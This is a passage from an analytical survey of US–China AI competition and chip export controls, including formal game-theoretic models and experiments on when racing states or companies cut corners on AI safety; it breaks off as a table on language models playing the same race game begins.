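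China had wanted its own chips long before the controls. It started the chip fund in 2014, and its five-year plans made self-reliance in technology a national priority from 2016 onwards. The controls made an existing policy more urgent. They also gave Chinese companies a reason to cooperate, because a company that can buy Nvidia's best chips has little interest in a weaker Chinese alternative.

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues looked for a similar effect among software developers. They counted "forks", the copies developers make of a code project to change it, around major American policy announcements. Forks of Chinese projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American ones, a difference of roughly one extra fork of each Chinese project every eight weeks.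 After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also gave relatively more attention to methods that need less compute, such as compressing models.

These findings fit the idea that the controls pushed Chinese developers towards AI they could run and alter themselves, but the study describes them only as associations. New Chinese models may have attracted developers at the same time, and both governments had supported open-source AI before the controls became strict. The forks also reflect what developers did, which may have little to do with the government's spending.

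China now influences the United States too. Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to download, and Nvidia and other American companies argue that the United States needs widely used open models of its own. The US Department of Energy has started a Genesis Open Models Initiative for scientific research. The popularity of Chinese models may be one reason, but scientists would find free models useful anyway.

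### The reaction to DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, and it claimed to have spent only $6 million on training. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* points out that people were wrong to conclude that China had caught up, since almost two years later its models were still about six months behind.

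The dates do not support the idea that DeepSeek set off a spending race. President Trump made American dominance in AI official policy on 23 January, four days before Nvidia's shares fell. The European Commission announced InvestAI on 11 February, at a Paris summit that had been planned for months. It could just as well have been responding to OpenAI's Stargate project, a plan announced on 21 January to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. South Korea's acting president, Choi Sang-mok, came closest to a direct response. In February he promised to obtain 10,000 GPUs within the year and said that competition was shifting from companies to entire national innovation systems.

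DeepSeek had a clearer effect on how American politicians argue. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Washington came under pressure again in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which almost matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the price. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American AI policy as being at a crossroads.

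The American responses under discussion were mostly restrictions. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that the administration might ban Chinese models. The Commerce Department has also tightened its rules on how data centres in other Asian countries rent chips to Chinese companies, though this may have had another cause, since it followed a scandal involving Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed. China therefore tends to respond to American restrictions by spending more, while the United States tends to respond to Chinese progress with restrictions and looser rules at home.

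### Other reasons to spend

Governments have good reasons to fund AI that do not involve a rival, such as South Korea's slow growth and shrinking workforce. When President Lee Jae Myung presented the 2027 budget to his cabinet, he said that AI, the move to cleaner energy and the reorganisation of supply chains were reshaping the world economy. He wanted South Korea to become a global leader in advanced technology, but the problems he described would remain even if no other country tried to lead. China's targets for the use of AI in factories and devices would also make sense if it had no competitors.

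Some governments worry more about their allies than their rivals. South Korea wants its own language model partly because officials fear restrictions on AI exports. The best models come from the United States, its main military ally, and South Korea would be hurt more if the United States withheld them than if China released a new one. European governments have a similar reason to want their own data centres. This spending responds to another state, but it is meant more to protect against losing access than to get ahead.

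Companies have their own reasons to encourage governments. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Most witnesses represented the technology industry. Leach finds that participants dismissed other ways of governing AI as impractical or even anti-American. The study shows whom the senators listened to and what they heard, but not whether the testimony changed any votes.

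American AI companies also have a commercial reason to warn about China. Bloomberg Businessweek asked several models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, in an article republished by El Financiero. The work cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. Polsia, a small American company, cut its AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 a month by switching mostly to a Chinese model. A ban on Chinese models would bring some customers like this back to American ones. The companies may be right about the security risks, but their warnings are weak evidence of what China intends.

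Politicians can also use a rival to defend a decision they made for other reasons. South Korea's budget minister, Park Hong-geun, promised to invest the extra tax revenue from chips in new industries as global competition for AI leadership intensified. But without that revenue he would have had much less to invest, however intense the competition was.

### Two decisions without the rival

The third phase of China's chip fund is a useful case because it can be compared with two earlier phases. Those began in 2014 and 2019, so a third was due in 2024, when it began. The second phase was 47% larger than the first. If the third had grown at the same rate, it would have been about 300 billion yuan instead of 344 billion. By this simple estimate, the state would have provided most of the money even without the 2022 controls.

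The estimate probably understates the American influence. The second phase began a few months after Washington restricted sales to Huawei in May 2019, so rivalry may already have raised the growth rate used here. The fund also shifted from supporting chipmakers in general in its earlier phases to emphasising AI chips and chipmaking equipment in the third. If Chinese companies could still buy whatever they wanted from Nvidia, China would have much less reason to fund these in particular. Without American controls, China would probably have started the third phase at about the same time, but made it somewhat smaller and spent more of it on ordinary chips.

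South Korea's government made a comparable decision when it proposed raising the 2027 budget for the three megaprojects and AI by 97.2%, from about 10.8 trillion won to 21.3 trillion. Much of the rest of the budget grew too. The Korea Times reported in September that support for young people was to rise by 53.5%, to 43.3 trillion won, which competition with other countries does not explain. The government's whole research budget eventually rose by 11%, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026).

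These rates give a rough range for what might have happened if AI had received no special priority.

| If the megaprojects and AI had grown at the rate of... | Budget for 2027, in trillion won | Amount still to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Support for young people (53.5%) | 16.6 | 4.7 |
| All government research (11%) | 12.0 | 9.3 |
| Actual proposal (97.2%) | 21.3 | None |

Something specific to AI and chips must therefore explain between 4.7 and 9.3 trillion won. It could be rivalry, or it could be that South Korea already makes the memory chips that AI needs, so its government would expect the best return there. The robots, chip factories and training courses would probably have received much of their money without rivalry. The 5.2 trillion won for a Korean foundation model is harder to explain without reference to other countries, although the main concern there seems to be losing access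 to American AI.

Foreign competition also affects South Korea's AI budget through tax revenue from chips. If American and Chinese companies had bought half as many chips, the budget would probably have been smaller even if the country's leaders were just as worried about falling behind. In that sense, the AI race between other countries pays for a large part of South Korea's plan. This differs from a technology race in the strict sense, in which a government speeds up because it expects its rivals to.

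### Is "race" the right word?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputes the common belief that China is racing the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He writes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mostly agree. They add that some people who promote the story probably believe it, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the Chinese threat. They see little public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first, and note that neither country has the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They also doubt that Washington is racing consistently, because it has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that thought superintelligence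 was close and would decide the future balance of power would be unlikely to let its rival buy the means to build it. However, officials might also allow such sales to keep China dependent on American chips, so the H200 decision is not conclusive.

China's published plans support Ó hÉigeartaigh on this point. They set no target for superintelligence and mention general AI only briefly. A secret programme is possible, but a serious one would need a large share of the country's scarce advanced chips, and that would be hard to hide from Chinese companies competing for the same chips.

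The other side can point to how hard China competes to build the best current models. The State Council's 2017 plan set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Chinese companies have repeatedly released models close to the frontier. Anthropic says Alibaba ran a distillation campaign of 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, aimed at software engineering and long tasks, and that MiniMax ran a smaller one aimed at coding. Several leading Chinese developers deny relying on distillation, and Anthropic is their competitor. If the accusations are true, Chinese companies are working hard to keep up in the skills that matter most for building better AI.

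None of this shows that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence. Alibaba would want a good coding model for its customers even if the government had no view on it. Copying a leader is also a cheap way to stay a few months behind, and it gets harder as the follower catches up. But the Chinese government pays for the high-end training chips that frontier models need, and has clearly done so more urgently since the US imposed its controls.

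Much of the disagreement is about which race people mean. On current evidence, China and the United States are in a technology race over chips, where each has changed its policy because of the other. Their companies also compete to build the best models, with some help from both states. The evidence that Beijing is racing to superintelligence is much weaker, but this is the claim American politicians and companies use to argue that slowing down would be too dangerous.

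### How a false belief could start a race

A government that wrongly believes its rival is racing may speed up, and the rival may start racing in response. Suppose two governments each choose between holding their AI programmes steady and speeding them up. The numbers show how much one government values each outcome.

| Its own choice | If the rival holds steady | If the rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
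| Hold steady | 3 | 0 |
| Speed up | 2 | 1 |

Both governments would prefer to hold steady together, because a race is expensive. But each would rather speed up than be left behind. With these numbers, speeding up becomes the better choice once a government thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to speed up. At 60%, for example, holding steady is worth 1.2 on average and speeding up is worth 1.4.

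Suppose the first government puts the chance that its rival will speed up at 60%, although the rival plans to hold steady. The first government speeds up. The rival sees the new data centres and restrictions, concludes that a race has begun and speeds up too. Each government ends up with 1 instead of 3, and the rival's response seems to confirm the first government's estimate. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because both sides would hold steady if each could be sure the other would. If a government would gain by speeding up whatever its rival did, correcting a false belief would not stop it from racing.

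The history of export controls partly resembles this. American officials restricted chip exports because they feared Chinese progress. The controls then made Chinese self-reliance more urgent, and Americans can cite the resulting chip programme as proof of China's ambition. But China was already funding its own chip industry, and the American fear had some basis. Rendall and colleagues warn that the same could happen with superintelligence. China may not be racing now, but it may feel forced to if it becomes convinced that the United States is. Clancy and Naugle's diagram adds a step in which each side also tries to damage the other's supply of chips, power or skilled workers.

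People do not always accept better information, though it should help. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough for the United States to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that Americans often ignore the measured gap between models and point to some other Chinese advantage, such as electricity or talent. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot make up for missing chips. A few famous researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

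Qian blames part of the confusion on readers of Chinese policy documents who mistake the government's ambitions for achievements. Chinese officials make this mistake easier by publishing unexplained figures, such as 80% AI "penetration" in industry. Such figures may impress people in China, but they also give American officials who take them literally another reason to think the United States is losing.

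## Why might a race make states less careful?

Researchers use formal models to work out when rivalry would lead states to cut corners on AI safety. They make assumptions about what each side wants and can do, then work out mathematically what follows. The models cannot show that real governments behave this way. They are most useful for identifying which facts matter, such as how close the rivals are and how much each would mind losing.

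### A leader and a close rival

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early model that several later ones extend. Two or more sides compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each side has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a side down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the side with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

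Each side values the possible outcomes as follows:

- 1 if it wins safely
- 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it

A side with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two sides, each knows the other's capability, and the rival trails the leader by Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the rival can win only with a safety below s − Δ. It can undercut the leader in this way, which is worth just under s − Δ, or let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e). Undercutting is better when

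s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e without giving the rival a reason to undercut it. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses s = min(1, Δ/e). Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but explain the undercutting step only in words.

| Gap (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Rival's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
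| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 90% |

Halving the gap or doubling the enmity halves the leader's safety. The leader wins in every row, but the rival still limits how careful the leader can be. In the first row, for example, the rival's safety is 0.3, and the leader would lose if it raised its own safety above 0.5.

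Both sides can end up worse off than they need to be. In the third row, the leader's position is worth 0.25 and the rival's 0.15. If the leader could commit to full safety whatever its rival did, the rival would win with a safety of almost 0.9, which would be worth about 0.9 to the rival and 0.54 to the leader. But the leader would be tempted to break its promise, because it could win by cutting its safety slightly. The rival would respond with a cut of its own, and the cuts would continue until the positions were again worth 0.25 and 0.15. With an enmity of 1, the leader would not want to make the promise, since it would gain nothing from a rival's safe victory.

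### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also compared what happens when the sides know less. They assumed that each side's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two sides:

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Neither side knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
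|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When neither side knows how capable it is, neither has a reason to cut safety. In the first row, if one side lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises by about five percentage points, because the two sides are seldom close enough for such a small cut to matter. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry a 10% chance of disaster, which cancels out the gain.

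A side that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when it is weak. Disaster is then likely only if both sides are weak, because otherwise a stronger and more careful side wins. When each side knows both capabilities, the leader cuts corners whenever its rival is close. In the first row, this happens so often that full knowledge is the most dangerous case. In the second row, where enmity is lower, full knowledge is safer than knowing only one's own capability.

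This doesn't mean governments should hide their progress. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Complete ignorance is also unrealistic for the United States and China, since outsiders regularly publish estimates of the gap between their models.

### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that choose in each period whether to deploy a risky technology, deploy a weaker version that they already understand well, or wait until they understand the risky one better. Their knowledge grows partly by chance, so the state that is behind may catch up.

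A state that is behind in the race waits if it has little chance of winning or doesn't much mind losing. It is dangerous if it is hostile and has a real chance of winning by gambling. Stafford and colleagues compare such a state to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by cheating.

A simplified version with one decision shows why both conditions matter. Suppose the leader will win safely unless the laggard deploys now. If the laggard deploys, it wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise still loses. With the same payoffs as before, deploying is worthwhile for the laggard when w × e > d × (1 − e), that is, when enmity (e) is above d/(w + d).

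| Chance that the gamble wins | Chance of disaster | The laggard gambles if enmity is above |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.67 |

Contrary to the earlier result, a closer race can be less dangerous, depending on how the laggard behaves. A hostile laggard that catches up may become more careful, because it can now get the same performance from a version it understands better. The shared risk then falls, according to the published summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*. If the two states are only moderately hostile, the risk rises when the laggard catches up, because the laggard had been waiting until then.

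American chip controls would therefore make AI safer if they left China with no realistic chance of winning the race, but they could increase the danger if China stayed close enough to take risks to win and the controls made it more hostile.

Better safety research can also backfire. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3. When each use of the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, both states hold back from using it. Below about 17%, both always use the most powerful version they can. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore increase the total danger. Economists call this risk compensation, as when drivers with better brakes drive faster. It matters less when enmity is high, because the states are more likely to use the dangerous version anyway. Larger safety improvements also help eventually, because making the most powerful version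 safer can only reduce the risk once both states are using it.

### How decisive is a small lead?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the side with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. If one state's capability minus safety is k higher than the other's, it wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where m measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 50% chance of winning if m is 0, 62% if m is 5 and over 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches min(1, Δ/e), so the earlier formula is a special case of this model.

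Races are usually more dangerous when even a small advantage can decide the winner, because a state then gains more by cutting corners on safety than it would if winning depended mostly on luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore expect states to be more careful early on, when nobody knows which research will work, and less careful as the goal gets closer. They also warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress could increase the danger.

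Luck also affects whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities or only their own. States that know each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. In a more decisive race, where luck matters less, the second effect is stronger and public knowledge is more dangerous. In a less decisive race, public knowledge is safer. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch happens when m is about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Public knowledge can therefore be more dangerous even when luck still matters a good deal.

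Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile race of the 1950s as an example of the danger of secrecy. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 the Americans had discovered that the Soviets had only four, compared with their own 40. The false estimate probably sped up the American build-up but cannot explain all of it, since the United States had over 1,000 missiles by 1965 and built most of them after learning the truth. The number of missiles is also weak evidence of how carefully either side tested them.

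### Three companies and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing AI companies in one country. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its compute to use for making AI more capable. Going faster improves its chance of leading the market but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at one company would ruin all three.

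Gan compares this race with a common rule, which sets the same research share for every company to maximise their joint value.

| | Racing | Common rule | Common rule with at most 12 months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute spent on capability research | 50% | 0.06% | 7.7% |
| Length of the takeoff period | 18 months | 69 months | 30 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 6% | 47% |

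The figures in the racing column are inputs, not predictions of how long a race would take. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the 50% research share, then set the benefit of a head start so that racing companies would choose that share. The 69 months and the 6% are results, but they depend on the same scenario. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, a common rule would reduce it to about 4%, a much smaller drop in percentage points.

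Gan explains the large difference by asking when a company would accept one more month of delay. Under the common rule, the companies accept it if it reduces the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for getting their profits later. A racing company requires a reduction of about 8.3 points, partly because it counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, but mostly because it could lose the market to its competitors if it waits alone.

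One company can therefore do little by slowing down alone. If it adopted the common-rule pace, its competitors would reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, compared with 6% if all the companies followed the rule. Better safety work helps, but racing companies would offset some of the benefit by going faster. If they all raised the share of compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, they would also raise their capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would then be 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed.

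The 69 months is not an estimate of the best pace for society, because Gan leaves out what customers would lose by waiting years for better AI and what people outside the companies would lose in a catastrophe. He also leaves out foreign competitors. A government could impose a common rule on its own companies but not on China's or America's, so a single country would probably benefit less from one.

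In Gan's model, complete openness would work as well as a common rule. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow down. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' result, which applies when rivals know how capable a competitor is but don't have its technology. Real companies are much less open. Even those that publish their models usually do so after a delay and keep some research private.

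### Does safety slow development?

All these models assume that a side can gain an advantage by being less careful. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes this condition explicit, describing the race between two economies as a prisoner's dilemma if safety work slows the growth of capability. Each economy then gains by cutting safety, whatever the other does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites safety researchers who left OpenAI and other companies in 2024 and said that commercial deadlines were taking priority. Their departures suggest that people inside these companies see a conflict between speed and safety, but don't show how much time safety work takes.

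Some safety work makes a system more useful to its owner. An army has little use for a drone that attacks its own soldiers, and a factory cannot use a robot that often breaks things. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which a careless side develops faster but may ruin itself. The table shows a simplified version of this model for a short race in which the final prize matters most. Careless sides work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, two equally fast sides share the prize, and a value of 1 means winning the whole prize at the careful speed.

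| A side's own choice | If its rival is careful | If its rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5 | 0 |
| Careless, with a 60% chance of ruin | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Careless, with a 90% chance of ruin | 0.15 | 0.075 |

If the chance of ruin is 60%, each side does better by being careless, although both would prefer to be careful together. At 90%, a side does better by being careful if its rival is careful too. Han and colleagues find that careful behaviour spreads once the chance of ruin is above 78%. Below 33%, both sides are better off being careless, because the benefit of extra speed outweighs the danger. Rules that force everyone to be careful help mainly when the chance is between 33% and 78%.

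The 78% threshold is probably too high, because these payoffs give a careful side nothing even when its careless rival ruins itself. In reality, the careful side might then go on to win. If it won the whole prize, being careful against a careless rival would be worth 0.6 when the chance of ruin is 60%, twice as much as being careless.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives other reasons companies may choose to be careful, such as their reputation, lawsuits and customers who avoid unsafe products. But customers often cannot tell how safe a complex AI system is. These incentives work best against failures that happen often and affect the buyer. They are much weaker against the dangers that race models are usually about, which are catastrophes that are rare or mostly harm people other than the buyer.

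### Is there one winner?

A race is less dangerous if coming second is almost as good as winning. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, enmity is how much a state loses if another state wins. With a capability gap of 0.1 between the leader and the next state, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.1 raises the leader's safety from 0.1 to 1. Enmity could be high even between friendly states if the winner gained lasting power over everyone else.

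*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the winner would gain such power. It concludes that racing is in nobody's interest, because the benefits of winning may be smaller and the dangers greater than supporters believe. Askell and colleagues add that companies entering a market later can often learn from the first one's research and mistakes. They also say that AI development may have no finish line. Competitors would then still have a reason to hurry, especially when they are close, but losing the lead for a few months would matter less.

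Han and colleagues found that the length of the race matters for a similar reason. In their example, the final prize is worth 10,000 and each step is worth 4. If the race takes 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step, so speed matters most. If it takes a million steps, the prize adds only 0.01 per step, and careful sides usually do better, unless carelessness is both unlikely to cause ruin and hard to detect.

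Whether a race has one winner depends on what states are competing for. Countries that want wider use of AI in factories and hospitals can all succeed. A race to control the first superintelligence could have a single winner, if such a system gave its owner a lasting military advantage. Officials who use the word "race" for both kinds of competition may exaggerate how much they would lose by coming second in ordinary uses of AI.

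### Is a state one player?

A president, the armed forces, a regulator and a chipmaker may want different things, but models of a race usually treat each state as having a single set of preferences. The US government's inconsistent policy on chip sales to China may reflect such differences.

The divisions within a state could make a race more or less dangerous. A government can impose the same safety rules on all its companies, which no single company could do, and it has to consider people outside the industry. But officials may care more about being blamed for falling behind than about a disaster that might come after they leave office. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials could tolerate a 10% or higher risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

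Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. In their model, a democracy is less careful when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. The assumption is based mainly on research into military casualties and may not apply to AI. An elected government could also be more impatient than an unelected one, for example before an election.

### Does a disaster harm everyone?

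*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* disputes the common expectation that a large enough danger will stop a race by itself. It argues that states will remove safeguards if they see the harm from coming second as unlimited. That assumption is extreme, because few defeats would be worse than a catastrophe that also destroys the winner. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues instead that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two equally advanced companies pause if their AI is only slightly ahead of safety research but race if it is far ahead.

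The danger also depends on who suffers from a failure. Armstrong and colleagues assume that everyone does. Suppose instead that a failed project ruins only the side that built it, and leaves the other side as well off as if its own project had succeeded. Letting the leader finish first is then worth 1 − se to the rival, because the rival loses something only if the leader succeeds. The rival undercuts when s − Δ > 1 − se, so the leader's safety becomes (1 + Δ)/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1.

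| Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety if a disaster harms everyone | If it ruins only the side responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The sides are much more careful in the last column because a rival can wait for the leader to fail, but the race still makes them less safe than they would be alone. Stafford and colleagues likewise find that their main results hold when disasters mostly harm the state responsible. In that case, however, a state has one less reason to hurry, because it doesn't need to act first to prevent its rival from causing a disaster.

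A disaster that mostly harms other countries would be worse than either case. For example, a state might release a cyberweapon that criminals then steal and use abroad. The state would get most of the benefit and suffer little of the harm, so it would have less reason to be careful even without a rival.

### What a third country changes

South Korea wants to be one of the top three AI powers, which would add a third competitor. If all three were equally likely to have any given capability, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues would give a clearly higher risk. The table again uses a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1.

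| What each side knows | Chance of disaster with two sides | With three sides |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own | 33% | 50% |
| All capabilities | 42% | 53% |

But South Korea trails the leaders, and its model contest has made this fairly public. When all sides know each other's capabilities and have the same enmity, only the gap between the top two affects the leader's safety. If the leader's capability is 1, its rival's is 0.8 and South Korea's is 0.6, the leader chooses the same level of safety as it would without South Korea. If South Korea reached 0.9, the gap would shrink from 0.2 to 0.1 and the leader's safety would halve.

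Even that assumes South Korea is as hostile to the leader as the rival is. If the leader is the United States, South Korea's main ally, South Korea would probably much prefer an American victory to a disaster. When enmity differs, each competitor's gap is divided by its own enmity, and the leader's safety level is the lowest result. Suppose China is 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.4, and South Korea is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.1. China's figure is 0.5 and South Korea's is 1, so the United States chooses a safety level of 0.5 because of China alone.

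Stafford and colleagues' model also suggests that South Korea would wait, because it is unlikely to win by gambling and would lose less from an American victory. Their main results hold when they add a third state. A three-state race is safest with one leader and two laggards if enmity is low, but with all three level if enmity is high and the laggards are capable.

Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled only two states, but their results suggest that a trailing country could make a race more dangerous in two ways. It may take risks that it would avoid if it knew how far behind it was. And if its own tests are dangerous, it adds to the total risk even if it never wins. In their model, when the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, both states become less careful, because each benefits less from its own precautions.

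Gan's model fits South Korea less well. In the model, adding a third company raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, but all the companies have the same compute and technology. A Korean developer with a few thousand GPUs would put much less pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic than another company of their size would.

South Korea could have more influence as a supplier of memory chips. The models have different implications for how it should use this influence. Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, helping the leader would widen its lead and make it more careful. In Stafford and colleagues' model, helping a hostile but capable laggard catch up could also reduce the risk. Stafford and colleagues advise against basing policy on this result alone, and suggest that other countries may do more good by helping the rivals trust each other. Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous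 in their model, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, or in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

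## Do people and states in a race take more risks?

Formal models predict that rivals will cut corners when they benefit from it. Researchers have tested this by paying people to play a race game, and historians can study races that states have run. The experiments have clear rules but small stakes. States faced enormous stakes in the historical races, but nobody can rerun those races without the rival to see whether the states would have taken fewer risks.

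### A race between pairs of people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play the part of competing companies. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved it forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Players also earned points in every round:

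| A player's own choice | If the rival chose safe | If the rival chose unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A winner could suffer a setback and lose all their points from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Losers always kept what they had earned.

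The researchers' two main predictions, registered in advance, were that people would be more careful with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that people's general willingness to gamble would predict how often they chose unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. People chose unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and their willingness to gamble, measured by a choice among six bets before the race, did not predict how often they did so.

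In the 10% group, people chose the unsafe option 64% of the time. This is weak evidence that a lower risk makes people less careful, because the researchers added the group after seeing the earlier results, and its members differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in unsafe choices is not statistically significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and willingness to gamble.

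The scoring may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Suppose two players choose safe throughout a nine-round race. Each ends with 59 points, 9 from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize. If one player chooses unsafe once, that player wins by half a step and gets 110.4 points. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, the player's chance of a setback is 10%, so the average score is about 99 points. An occasional unsafe choice therefore raised a player's expected score in every group, as long as the rival did not respond by choosing unsafe too.

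### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards. These findings are exploratory. The researchers had not predicted them, so they are more likely to include patterns that arose by chance.

Most clearly, people tended to choose unsafe just after their rival had. In the fullest of the main regressions, a player who was level with their rival and had just chosen safe had about 83% higher odds of choosing unsafe if the rival had just done so. In the type of model the researchers had preregistered, which gives each pair its own general level of unsafe play, the increase was only about 33% and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

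The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker than the study's title suggests. In a simpler regression, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose the unsafe option, though the difference was not statistically significant at the usual level. In the fullest regression, the effect of position depended on what both players had done in the previous round. The table shows that regression's coefficients as changes in odds.

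| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +23% |

Players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, but mainly when both players had just been careful. This result is barely significant at the usual 5% level in the fullest regression (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression leaves out players' first choices.

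Players who were behind also had a good reason to choose unsafe that was unrelated to fear. If they expected to lose, unsafe choices earned them more points at no risk, because only winners could suffer a setback. An AI disaster could harm the losers of a race as well as the winner, so the experiment leaves out one of the main reasons a trailing state might have to be careful.

The study also cannot show how much risk competition adds, because everyone in it had a rival. To measure that, researchers would need a comparison group of people working alone towards a fixed prize. Some of them would probably choose the unsafe option too, since it paid more in every round. The players were online volunteers earning a few pounds, and officials responsible for a country might behave differently.

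### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. They compared how often each player chose the unsafe option and which facts about the race best predicted its next choice. Fernández Domingos and Han worked on both this study and the human experiment, so the two are not independent.

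| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of its next choice |
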